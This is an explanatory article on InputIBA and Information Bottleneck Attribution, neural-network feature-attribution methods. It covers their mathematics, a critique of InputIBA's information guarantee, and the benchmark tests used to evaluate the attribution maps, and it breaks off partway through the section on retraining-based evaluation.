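# InputIBA: information-bottleneck attribution at the input, by Yang Zhang, Ashkan Khakzar and co-authors

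## Feature attribution and the method that InputIBA extends

InputIBA explains single predictions of a neural network by scoring how much each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, mattered to the prediction. Yang Zhang and Ashkan Khakzar, who contributed equally, presented it with Yawei Li, Azade Farshad, Seong Tae Kim and Nassir Navab in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. The method extends Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which Schulz, Sixt and colleagues introduced in *Restricting the Flow* (2020). IBA measures information inside the network and enlarges the result to the size of the image, whereas InputIBA measures information at the input.

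The paper is also part of Khakzar's (2023) doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, which reprints it between a chapter on pathways of neurons and a chapter on testing attributions with inputs generated from the model.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to one prediction of a model. In the notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a model turns an input with d features into a single number, such as its score for the class "dog", and an attribution method returns d numbers that divide the credit or blame among the features. An attribution map shows these scores as a heatmap over a photograph. For a picture of a dog, the map might be bright over the ears and snout and dark over the grass.

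People want such maps because a model can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Khakzar's group rebuilt a pneumonia classifier whose accuracy matched that of radiologists, and Khakzar reports that in many cases the features it used did not correspond to the disease. A map is useful if it exposes this problem, but worse than no map if it wrongly shows the classifier relying on the lungs.

### Why attributions are hard to check

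Six other methods appear repeatedly in comparisons with InputIBA. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient of the output (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly) along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image. DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley value, which in game theory is an average of a player's contributions to all the coalitions that player could join. Guided Backpropagation passes the gradient back from the output to the pixels, keeping only its positive parts at each step. GradCAM weights the activation maps of the last convolutional layer by the gradient and sums them. Extremal Perturbations searches for a smooth-edged region of the image that is enough on its own to keep the prediction. LIME hides random parts of the input, records the outputs, fits a simple linear model to them and uses the model's weights as the scores.

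These methods do not agree. For one photograph of a dog, Zhang and colleagues obtained visibly different maps. GradCAM, IBA and InputIBA marked the ears and the snout, Extremal Perturbations marked the snout, and Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP gave positive and negative scores in a pattern that seemed random to the researchers. Krishna, Han and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). On photographs, the rank correlation between the pixel scores of Integrated Gradients and those of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001, or practically zero. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, another approximation of the Shapley value, was about 0.90, but these two methods scored whole patches of the image. Disagreement may therefore be worst at the level of single pixels, where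 InputIBA works. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their own work.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Measuring a pixel's contribution requires deciding what its absence would look like, and a black pixel, a blurred one and an average one can each give a different answer. Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts between methods to such choices and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

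Attribution maps are hard to check because nobody knows which features an ordinary trained network uses. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a locomotive whose map highlights the tracks. The map may be wrong, or the network may recognise trains by their tracks, in which case the map is faithful, meaning that it marks the features the network used, and the viewer's expectation is wrong. Maps that look right may also be misleading. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that informative structures often stand out visually, as brain lesions do against the surrounding tissue in a scan, so a method that only picks out conspicuous things can appear to explain the network well.

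### Mutual information and KL divergence

IBA uses a different idea of importance, in which a region matters to the extent that the network needs information from it. Khakzar treats this as one legitimate view of relevance, alongside the Shapley value. Two quantities from information theory make the idea exact.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, write it as I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. For example, if X is equally likely to be high or low, the mutual information is one bit when Y reveals which it is and zero when Y is unrelated noise.

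KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q. It is the average, under P, of log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities under P and Q. It is zero when the distributions are the same. It is never negative, and IBA's guarantee depends on this.

Suppose that Z is a noisy copy of R. Z has the distribution P(Z|R) for a given value of R, and a broader distribution, P(Z), across all values of R. The mutual information between R and Z is the KL divergence of P(Z|R) from P(Z), averaged over R. If there is so much noise that Z no longer depends on R, the two distributions are the same and the mutual information is zero.

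### How IBA scores an image

IBA leaves the weights of the trained network alone and inserts one extra layer, the bottleneck, somewhere in the middle. Call the latent features at that point R; these are the values that a hidden layer computes from the image. For each of them the bottleneck passes on a mixture of signal and noise:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Here λ is the mask, a set of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each latent feature. A feature passes unchanged where λ is 1 and is completely replaced by the noise ε where λ is 0. The noise is Gaussian, with the feature's usual mean and variance, so that the later layers still receive values of the usual size. The rest of the network then makes its prediction from Z.

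IBA adjusts the mask to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = cross-entropy + β × information

Cross-entropy is low when the network gives the target class a high probability. The information term estimates how much information Z still contains about R, and β sets the weight of this term. A small β lets nearly all the information through, while a very large β makes the mask replace the whole layer with noise. When Schulz and colleagues used a very large β on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probability of the correct class fell to zero and the map became uniform.

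The main version of IBA fits a new mask for every image. The mask starts at about 0.993 everywhere, so the network at first behaves almost as usual. IBA then optimises the mask in ten steps, each using ten copies of the image with different noise, so one map requires 100 runs of the network. Blurring the mask slightly during fitting prevents a grid pattern that pooling and strided layers would otherwise produce. Schulz and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict masks in a single pass, but they recommend the per-image version because it performed better.

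IBA's final scores are amounts of information, measured in bits, rather than mask values. IBA computes a KL divergence for each latent feature and sums the results over the channels, the parallel feature maps that a convolutional layer produces. It then interpolates the resulting grid, which has one number per position, to the size of the image. In the opening example of Schulz and colleagues, the faces of some monkeys receive up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree receives almost none.

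### Why a score of zero carries a guarantee

The information term depends on P(Z), which is not feasible to compute because it requires integrating over every possible value of the feature map R. Schulz and colleagues therefore replace P(Z) with a simpler distribution, Q(Z), a Gaussian that has the usual mean and variance of R and treats all the features as independent. They justify the Gaussian shape by arguing that activations after linear and convolutional layers tend to have it, but they concede that the features are generally not independent.

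With Q(Z) in place the information term has a closed form. For a feature that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the KL divergence of P(Z|R) from Q(Z) is

−ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²r²]/2 − 1/2

in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. At r = 1 this gives 0 bits for λ = 0, about 0.64 bits for λ = 0.5 and about 3.2 bits for λ = 0.9. The score reaches zero only when λ does, that is, when nothing but noise passes.

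The stand-in is wrong in a known direction. Inside the definition of mutual information is the logarithm of p(z|r)/p(z). Multiplying and dividing by q(z) splits it in two, and averaging each part gives

I[R, Z] = average KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z)) − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

IBA computes the first term on the right. The second term is the error from using Q(Z) instead of P(Z). This error is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so IBA can overstate the information a region provides but cannot understate it. If IBA's value for a region is zero, the true information is also zero. If the network still predicts the class from Z in that case, the region is not necessary for the prediction.

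This is an advantage over methods whose low scores carry no such guarantee, but it is a limited one, because the network may still use a region that it doesn't need. Schulz and colleagues say that the network may draw on a zero-scored region when there is no noise, and that the bottleneck may discard some of the evidence in an image with several objects of the same class. For example, the map for a picture of two dogs could show only one of them. The optimisation also changes what the network does. On ResNet-50, with the preferred β, the fitted masks raised the share of images classified correctly from 76.0% to 98.4% by removing evidence against the correct class. The map therefore shows what is sufficient for a class under noise, which may differ from what the network relied on in its ordinary run. The strict argument also covers only scores of exactly zero, which the fitted masks approach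 but don't reach.

Zhu and colleagues add some practical criticisms. The sampled noise makes maps vary from run to run (only slightly, according to Schulz and colleagues), and the choice of β can change the explanation considerably. The scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counts against the prediction. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a later bottleneck method for image-text models highlights a cat's face even when the text to be explained is about a dog.

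### The results of 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods. One test used the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the 11,849 images whose box covered less than a third of the picture. For a box of n pixels, they measured what share of the n highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the share was 0.593 for IBA and 0.441 for the best of the other methods, a variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Random scores reached 0.167. On ResNet-50, the share was 0.620 for IBA and 0.468 for the best of the other methods.

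IBA's lead is large and does not depend on one value of β, since the other two values that Schulz and colleagues tried on VGG-16 gave 0.566 and 0.568. But the boxes mark where people see the object, so if a network recognised locomotives by their tracks, a faithful map would score badly. Tests that degrade the image and measure the change in output reflect the model's behaviour more directly. IBA won three of the four comparisons on these tests and lost the fourth by 0.004. However, they had tuned IBA's settings on this kind of test, while they ran the rival methods with the settings their inventors suggested.

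### The trade-off between deep and early layers

IBA's user has to choose a layer for the bottleneck, and every choice has a drawback. Deep layers have low spatial resolution. In VGG-16, both research groups used conv4_1, which has a grid of 28 by 28 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each score therefore covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and interpolation can only smooth the edges between blocks. The resulting map is blurry and may show the right part of the image without showing which pixels in it mattered.

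Moving the bottleneck closer to the input gives a finer grid, but the Gaussian approximation fits badly there. The gap between P(Z) and Q(Z), which is the second term of the equation above, grows, so IBA overestimates information by more. Because the loss penalises information, the optimisation then replaces more features with noise, including ones that the prediction needs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this on VGG-16 with a photograph of a broom beside a trash can. As they move the bottleneck from conv4_1 back to conv1_1, the first layer, the scores spread evenly over the picture and the broom fades from the map.

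Enlarging the map also assumes that a position in the hidden layer corresponds to the same position in the image. Convolutional networks preserve this layout, but other architectures do not always do so. When Zhang and colleagues applied IBA to a recurrent network that classified film reviews, it gave high scores to all the words of their sample review. The bottleneck itself can still be used in other kinds of network, because the assumption concerns only the step from hidden layer to input. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied it to language models and reported better results than Integrated Gradients and LIME on four datasets. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) still use the approach in *TIB*, where they fit a noise mask to the hidden features of image-text models. But Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) object in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for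 Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* that a bottleneck in any single layer of a vision transformer misses evidence found in the others.

Zhang and colleagues wanted scores at the resolution of the input without the distortion that arises in early layers. They first fit a bottleneck in a deep layer, where the Gaussian approximation is most reasonable, then used the result to guide a second bottleneck on the pixels or words.

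## How InputIBA works and what its mathematics shows

InputIBA fits three masks to each image in sequence and outputs only the last. Ordinary IBA produces the first, the hidden-layer mask λ∗. The second, the GAN mask λ_G, transfers λ∗ to the pixels, and the third, Λ, refines λ_G.

### The three stages

InputIBA first applies IBA at a deep layer. This produces a mask, λ∗, and the mixture of signal and noise that the mask passes on, Z∗. Z∗ is a distribution because the noise is random.

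InputIBA then looks for a mask on the image I that has the same effect on that layer. It mixes the image with separate noise,

Z_G = λ_G I + (1 − λ_G)ε_G

and runs the mixture through f, the part of the network between the input and the bottleneck. It adjusts λ_G until f(Z_G) has nearly the same distribution as Z∗. If λ∗ kept the features that respond to a broom and dropped those for the trash can beside it, λ_G should let the broom's pixels through and cover the trash can with noise.

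Zhang and colleagues match the distributions with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from samples of a target distribution, here 200 draws of Z∗. They use the Wasserstein version, in which the generator is trained to reduce the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. Their generator is very small, with only λ_G and the mean and spread of the noise ε_G to adjust. It applies these to the image and to slightly altered copies of it.

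The last stage fits Λ, again on the pixels, with a loss of the same form as IBA's. The information penalty now depends on λ_G, so the GAN's proposal acts as a prior, or starting assumption, about which pixels should pass. InputIBA reports Λ itself as its map, whereas IBA converts its mask into bits before displaying it. A score of 0.6 in InputIBA's map therefore means that the mask multiplies the pixel's signal by 0.6 and fills the rest with noise. For the photograph of the broom, Λ marks the broom at full resolution and leaves out the trash can.

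### Why the search goes through a hidden layer

Extremal Perturbations uses a simpler method, fitting a mask to the pixels directly. Khakzar explains that InputIBA avoids this because a huge number of pixel masks satisfy that method's objective, and some of them are adversarial, meaning they look like random noise but change the output a great deal. Earlier methods exclude these by requiring the mask to be smooth, which loses detail. InputIBA instead requires the masked image to reproduce certain deep features. A deep feature responds to many pixels together, such as those of one object, so this requirement should favour masks that follow objects without forcing them to be smooth. Khakzar considers this guidance from deep features the main contribution of the work.

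The argument is an intuition rather than a proof. Khakzar drew it partly from experiments in which adversarial changes restricted to a network's critical neurons altered the critical parts of the image. Matching the hidden layer's distribution Z∗ narrows the search for a pixel mask, but more than one mask might produce that distribution, and the GAN only approximates it.

### Settings and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested InputIBA on VGG-16 and on their recurrent network for film reviews, an LSTM. An LSTM reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward, so its hidden values at one word also reflect earlier words. InputIBA fits the final mask to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the input, so it does not have to assign hidden-layer scores to single words.

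| | VGG-16 | Four-layer LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bottleneck | conv4_1, β = 10 | after the last LSTM layer, β = 15 |
| Discriminator | three convolutional and two fully connected layers | one recurrent layer |
| Final mask | on pixels, β = 20, 60 steps | on word embeddings, β = 30, 30 steps |

On VGG-16, the GAN trains for 20 epochs. Moving from images to text requires a new discriminator and new settings but no new theory, which supports the researchers' claim that the method is independent of architecture. The method still needs access to the network's hidden layers and gradients, so it cannot explain a model that a user can only query.

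InputIBA takes 24 seconds to produce one map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. The code in the researchers' repository, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *InputIBA*, trains the hidden bottleneck, the GAN and the input bottleneck from scratch for each image, so a thousand maps would take about six hours and forty minutes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra optimisation makes InputIBA slower than IBA, but add that speed may not matter for many uses. They also concede that the procedure is complex compared with a method such as GradCAM, and that this may discourage people from adopting it. The user also has more choices to make, including a layer, two values of β and how long to train the GAN.

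### What the final penalty measures

The penalty compares two noisy versions of a pixel. One is what Λ lets through from the original image. The other is what Λ would let through if the GAN mask had already covered part of the image with noise. Both are Gaussian, so the KL divergence between them has a closed form, which Zhang and colleagues give as Proposition 3. For a pixel that lies r standard deviations from its usual value, it is

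ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + r²Λ²(1 − λ_G)²]/[2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − 1/2

in nats. Take a pixel with r = 1 and Λ = 0.9, so that the final mask lets most of it through. If λ_G is also 0.9, then λ_GΛ is 0.81. The logarithm is ln(0.19/0.1), or 0.64, the fraction is 0.25, and the penalty is about 0.39 nats. Other values of λ_G give very different penalties for the same pixel and the same Λ:

| GAN mask λ_G | Penalty in nats |
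|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 |

The formula reduces to IBA's when λ_G = 0. When λ_G = 1, the penalty is zero for every Λ below 1, however much of the pixel passes.

This penalty measures how far the final mask departs from the GAN's proposal. Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to compute the mutual information between the image and its masked version. It cannot be that in general, because mutual information compares the noisy pixel with its distribution over all images, which cannot depend on the pixel's value in one particular image. The paper's reference distribution, which Remark 1 calls P(Z_I), does depend on that value. Its mean is λ_GΛI + (1 − λ_GΛ)μ, where I is the pixel's value in the image being explained and μ is its usual value. The GAN also fits λ_G to that image.

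IBA's penalty is guaranteed not to underestimate the true information only if the reference distribution is the same for every image. If the reference varies with the image, the penalty can be too high or too low.

For example, suppose that a pixel's values across images are Gaussian, that the GAN outputs λ_G = 1 for all of them and that Λ = 0.9. The signal then has 81 times the variance of the noise, so the penalty is zero even though the noisy pixel carries ½ ln 82, or about 2.2 nats, of information about the original.

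IBA's guarantee for zero scores therefore does not hold for InputIBA. In IBA, a penalty of zero means that no information passes, but in InputIBA it may only mean that the final mask matches the GAN's. A pixel with a Λ of exactly zero is still entirely noise, so if the network predicts the class anyway, it can do so without that pixel. This is true of any method that replaces pixels with noise, and it does not bound the information in a pixel with a small score. The GAN's mistakes are also harder to correct, because a pixel it wrongly lets through carries almost no penalty in the last stage.

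Remark 1 also depends on the unstated condition that both masks use the same random draw of noise. The reference version of a pixel contains noise from the GAN mask, with weight Λ(1 − λ_G), and from the final mask, with weight 1 − Λ. Zhang and colleagues give the total variance as (1 − λ_GΛ)²σ², where σ is the pixel's usual standard deviation. This adds the two weights before squaring, which is correct only for a shared draw. With independent draws, the variance would be [Λ²(1 − λ_G)² + (1 − Λ)²]σ². The formula also uses the pixel's usual mean and spread for the GAN's noise, although the GAN learns its own values for both.

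The effect on the example is moderate. Independent draws would change the penalty from 0.39 to 0.30 nats at λ_G = 0.9, and from 2.11 to 2.10 nats at λ_G = 0.1. Like IBA, InputIBA also uses a formula that treats all pixels as independent. Zhang and colleagues do acknowledge this simplification, and write that a better approximation would avoid it.

The penalty can still produce good maps. It pulls Λ towards a mask guided by deep features, which may be what a pixel-level method needs. But the mathematics no longer ties a score to an amount of information, so only tests of the maps can justify the penalty.

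### Cross-entropy and information about the label

The other half of the loss is cross-entropy. In principle a bottleneck should maximise I[Y, Z], the information that the masked input Z holds about the label Y. Minimising cross-entropy maximises a lower bound on this quantity, and Proposition 4 in the paper writes out the gap:

I[Y, Z] = average of ln[Φ(Y|Z)/p(Y)] + average KL(p(Y|Z) ‖ Φ(Y|Z))

Here Φ(Y|Z) is the probability the network gives a label, and p(Y|Z) is the label's true probability given the masked input. The first average rises as cross-entropy falls. The KL term is the gap, and it is zero when the network's probabilities equal the true ones.

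In Theorem 5, Zhang and colleagues show that, for explaining a single input, the mask with the lowest cross-entropy also maximises I[Y, Z] itself. They consider a small neighbourhood of inputs around the one to be explained and assume that all of them share one label and one distribution of Z. They admit that the assumption about Z fails for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the network's output. Under both assumptions, the true probability of the label is 1 whatever Z is. Minimising cross-entropy pushes the network's probability towards 1 as well, which closes the gap between the two probabilities.

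A label that never varies leaves no uncertainty for Z to reduce. If p(Y) describes the same neighbourhood, the label's probability is 1 with or without knowing Z, so I[Y, Z] is zero for every mask. All masks then maximise it equally, including one that replaces the whole image with noise. The theorem is true under its assumptions, but it gives no reason to prefer one mask to another.

Taking p(Y) from the full dataset does not solve the problem. For one of 1,000 equally common classes, the logarithm becomes ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats, but it is still the same for every mask because the proof sets p(Y|Z) to 1. The assumption about Z causes the same problem on its own, because if every nearby input gives the same distribution of Z, then Z cannot help distinguish between those inputs.

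The older justification, which the paper summarises in an appendix, still holds. Across a dataset, I[Y, Z], the information that the masked inputs Z carry about the label Y, is at least the label's entropy H(Y) minus the average cross-entropy. With 1,000 equally common classes and an average cross-entropy of 0.1 nats, the masked inputs must carry at least 6.8 nats about the label. For a single image with a known label, H(Y) is zero, so the bound is trivial.

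Cross-entropy also has a simpler justification that needs no information theory. A low value means that this network still gives the class a high probability after the mask has removed part of the input, which is much of what someone asking for an explanation wants to know.

### Enough evidence or all of it

IBA may show only one of two dogs because cross-entropy is already low once the network has enough evidence for the class, and further evidence barely lowers it. Suppose an image contains two patches, and either one alone gives the class a probability of 0.99. With both, the probability is 0.999, so the second patch lowers the cross-entropy by only about 0.009 nats. If β times the penalty for letting the second patch through is larger than that, the optimisation covers it with noise.

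InputIBA is likely to inherit such omissions from its first stage. If λ∗ drops a patch, Z∗ lacks that patch's features, so the GAN's training favors a low λ_G for its pixels. The last stage then penalizes restoring those pixels more heavily. In the worked example above, the penalty for the same pixel was more than five times as large at λ_G = 0.1 as at λ_G = 0.9.

This is a serious weakness in medicine, where a doctor may want to see every sign of a disease. To address it, Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced Inverse IBA in their MICCAI medical-imaging conference paper, *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*. They describe IBA as a preservation game, which keeps as little as possible while maintaining the prediction. Inverse IBA is a deletion game, which removes as little as possible to make the prediction fail.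 In the two-patch example, it has to remove both patches, so both appear on the map.

The change to the loss is small. Inverse IBA swaps the roles of signal and noise for the prediction, so that a feature with a mask value of 1 becomes noise, and it tries to raise the cross-entropy instead of lowering it:

Z_inv = λε + (1 − λ)R

loss = β × information − cross-entropy(Z_inv)

The information term still pushes λ towards 0, while the cross-entropy term pushes it towards 1 wherever a feature helps the prediction. Without the swap, both terms would push λ towards 0 and the map would be empty.

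Khakzar and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. One dataset, BrixIA, divides the lungs into six regions and grades the severity of COVID-19 in each from 0 to 3. For one patient, IBA marked two grade 3 regions as the basis for detecting that grade, whereas Inverse IBA marked every grade 3 region and one grade 1 region. The grade 1 region may be a false alarm, or the network may have responded to it.

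The researchers also measured how much the maps overlapped with areas marked by experts, dividing the shared area by the total area covered by either. On BrixIA, Inverse IBA scored higher than IBA for all three detectors, with 0.194 against 0.145 for grades 0 and 1, 0.245 against 0.13 for grade 2, and 0.243 against 0.222 for grade 3. On the NIH ChestX-ray8 dataset, which has boxes around eight kinds of abnormality, it scored lower, at 0.088 against 0.114. A map that includes every useful cue may extend beyond the box, so the lower score does not show that the map misrepresents the network. Deleting the marked features changed the output more for Inverse IBA than for IBA, but this is close to what Inverse IBA optimises.

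Inverse IBA can also miss evidence when the network needs two cues together, although Khakzar and colleagues write that it finds all regions with predictive information. If a class requires both a wheel and a handlebar, covering the wheel alone destroys the prediction, so the smallest deletion leaves the handlebar off the map. IBA would have to keep both. Each method can therefore miss evidence that the other would show.

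## The paper's experiments on trained networks

Zhang and colleagues claim that InputIBA's maps are sharper than IBA's and that they mark the features the network uses. A map's sharpness doesn't determine whether it marks the right features, so each claim needs its own tests. Effective Heat Ratio (EHR) tests sharpness by measuring how tightly a map fits the box drawn around an object. Deletion, Insertion and Sensitivity-N test faithfulness by altering the input and measuring the change in output. Two other tests also address faithfulness. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) trains a new network on images without their top-scored pixels, and the randomisation check replaces the trained weights with random ones to see whether the map changes.

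The ImageNet experiments all use one network, VGG-16. Schulz and colleagues tested IBA on ResNet-50 as well, and its one defeat came there, so a ranking on VGG-16 may not hold for other networks. Zhang and colleagues give exact figures for three of the ImageNet tests:

| Method | EHR (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.476 | 0.045 | 0.710 |
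| IBA | 0.356 | 0.090 | 0.713 |
| GradCAM | 0.283 | 0.133 | 0.703 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.421 | 0.132 | 0.529 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.421 | 0.135 | 0.676 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.430 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.155 | 0.210 | 0.358 |

### How tightly the maps fit the object

Zhang and colleagues object that the 2020 bounding-box score depends only on how the pixels are ranked. The score is the share of the n highest-valued pixels that fall inside a box of n pixels. Suppose a map assigns 1 to every pixel inside the box and 0 to every pixel outside it. The map gets a perfect score of 1, and it would still get 1 if the values outside the box rose to 0.25, or if the values inside fell to 0.25 instead.

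EHR is lower in both of those cases. The threshold starts low enough to let all the pixels through and rises until only the highest scores remain. The ratio at each threshold is the sum of the scores inside the box divided by the number of pixels above the threshold in the whole picture. EHR is the area under the curve of these ratios. Bright pixels outside the box increase the divisor, and dim pixels inside it reduce the sum.

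Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 ImageNet images whose box covered less than 33% of the picture. InputIBA scored 0.476, about a third higher than IBA's 0.356 and clearly above the 0.421 that Guided Backpropagation and Extremal Perturbations both scored. The standard errors are at most 0.007, so the lead is not due to chance.

EHR mainly measures how well a map concentrates on the object, although Zhang and colleagues call it a measure of how fine-grained the map is. The ideal map in the example above is a plain rectangle with no detail. Extremal Perturbations ties for second place even though it produces smooth-edged regions that lose the object's shape. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, which score single pixels, come last. EHR also falls when a few pixels have extreme scores, because rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 leaves all the other pixels close to 0. Schulz and colleagues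 had the opposite problem when they tried dividing the scores inside the box by the total score. A few extreme pixels dominated the sum, and plain gradient maps came out best on ResNet-50.

InputIBA has finer resolution by design, because it fits the final mask to the pixels. The EHR test shows that its maps also fit the object more tightly.

A tight fit is not evidence of faithfulness. Schulz and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation produces similar maps even after they randomise a large part of the network's learned weights. A map that barely changes under this randomisation will also keep most of its EHR.

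Khakzar believes sharpness should be used only to choose between methods that have already passed other tests of reliability. Among those, a sharper map is more useful, because a blurry one may mark the signs of pneumonia correctly but include so much of the surrounding area that a doctor cannot tell what the network responded to. Khakzar also believes that a map matching a person's expectations does not show that the method is reliable, because networks can classify ImageNet photographs from patterns that look nothing like the features people use.

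### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the randomisation check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights are randomised. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), which changes with the weights. An edge detector would fail the check because it draws the same outlines regardless of the network.

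Zhang and colleagues randomised VGG-16's weights layer by layer, from the last layer back towards the image, and produced a new InputIBA map at each step. They compared each map with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity across 1,000 images fell rapidly towards zero, so InputIBA passes this test of whether its maps depend on the network's weights.

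Later work suggests reading no more into this result than a pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise alone lowers SSIM. One factor in the formula is

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so, very nearly, is the score. A method that returned random dots would therefore do extremely well. InputIBA's masks also contain some randomness, because both the bottlenecks and the GAN use random samples. Comparing two runs on the unaltered network would show how much of the fall in similarity comes from this.

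Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when weights are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether trained or random, so the lake should stay dark on both maps. They conclude that the check can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps but cannot rank the methods that pass. The fall in InputIBA's similarity towards zero is therefore no reason to prefer it to IBA, whose similarity dropped by about 0.4 when Schulz and colleagues randomised only the last layer.

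A failed sanity check is also open to question. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observe that many test images contain a single centred object, which even an untrained network may pick out. They built images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it marked only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. When Binder and colleagues covered the top-scored regions with blurred patches, they found that it clearly beat Integrated Gradients, as it does on both Deletion and Insertion in the table above. Guided Backpropagation may therefore carry some information about the network, but its high EHR is no evidence of this, because its maps on ordinary photographs change so little under randomisation.

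### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion turns pixels black, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the network's output along the way. If the map gives the important pixels the highest scores, the output falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. Zhang and colleagues changed ten pixels at a time and averaged the areas over 2,000 ImageNet images.

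Zhang, Khakzar and co-authors write that InputIBA outperforms the other methods on ImageNet. It does on Deletion, where lower is better and it scores 0.045, compared with 0.090 for IBA and 0.133 for GradCAM. On Insertion, InputIBA and IBA are tied at 0.710 and 0.713, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.004, and GradCAM is close behind at 0.703.

Insertion measures how few of the top-scored pixels are enough for the prediction. IBA's loss already optimises something close to this, and InputIBA's two extra stages bring no measurable gain on Insertion. The evidence that InputIBA is more faithful than IBA on photographs therefore comes largely from Deletion.

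A known weakness of Deletion is that changing an image can disrupt a network without removing anything meaningful. Schulz and colleagues warn of this problem, so they also ran their own test in reverse, removing the lowest-scored parts first. Part of InputIBA's lead could arise because the altered images are unlike the training data, which can itself change the network's output. Deleting by a pixel-level map can speckle the picture with black dots, while a smooth map blacks out solid patches. But speckling cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients also delete scattered pixels and have the worst Deletion scores.

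The Insertion and Deletion results are harder to compare because the two tests fill in missing pixels differently. Zhang and colleagues used a blurred background for Insertion because inserting pixels onto a black one has a stronger adversarial effect, but they still replaced pixels with black for Deletion. InputIBA may lead on Deletion because it finds the pixels necessary for the network's prediction, or because black pixels affect the network in ways that blurred ones do not. Repeating Deletion with blurred pixels would help distinguish these explanations.

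### Masking pixels at random

Sensitivity-N checks whether pixels' scores match their effect on the output. It masks n pixels at random, adds up their scores and records how much the output changes, then computes the correlation between the two across many random masks. Zhang and colleagues used 200 masks for each value of n on each of 1,000 ImageNet images. InputIBA had the highest correlation of all the methods once n exceeded about 100, or 0.2% of the picture.

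InputIBA leads over nearly the whole range, but the lead may be a difference between weak correlations, because Zhang and colleagues describe masking pixels rather than tiles of pixels. When Schulz and colleagues masked single pixels on ResNet-50, every method's correlation fell within the lowest tenth of the scale, and the test hardly distinguished the methods. They switched to masking tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, which raised the correlations to as much as 0.3, and IBA then did best above about 2,000 masked pixels.

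Masking random pixels separates the methods poorly because large random masks cover similar amounts of an object. Suppose a dog fills a quarter of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A mask of 10,000 random pixels will cover about 2,500 pixels of the dog, with a standard deviation of only about 39. The summed scores and the amount of dog left visible therefore barely differ between masks. With 8 by 8 tiles, the standard deviation rises to about 310 pixels, so the test has more variation with which to compare the methods.

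The test also assumes that the effects of pixels add up. This suits methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores are meant to sum to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. InputIBA's mask values don't have this property, so its lead is more impressive than it would be for an additive method. But a low correlation could mean that the pixels interact rather than that the map is wrong.

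### Retraining on altered images

ROAR tries to remove the unseen-data effect by training a new network on the altered images. If accuracy stays high without the top-scored pixels, the map has missed features sufficient for the task. Since every method needs a new network for every share of pixels removed, Zhang and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They removed 10% to 90% of the pixels in 10-point steps and trained each network from scratch for 30 epochs.

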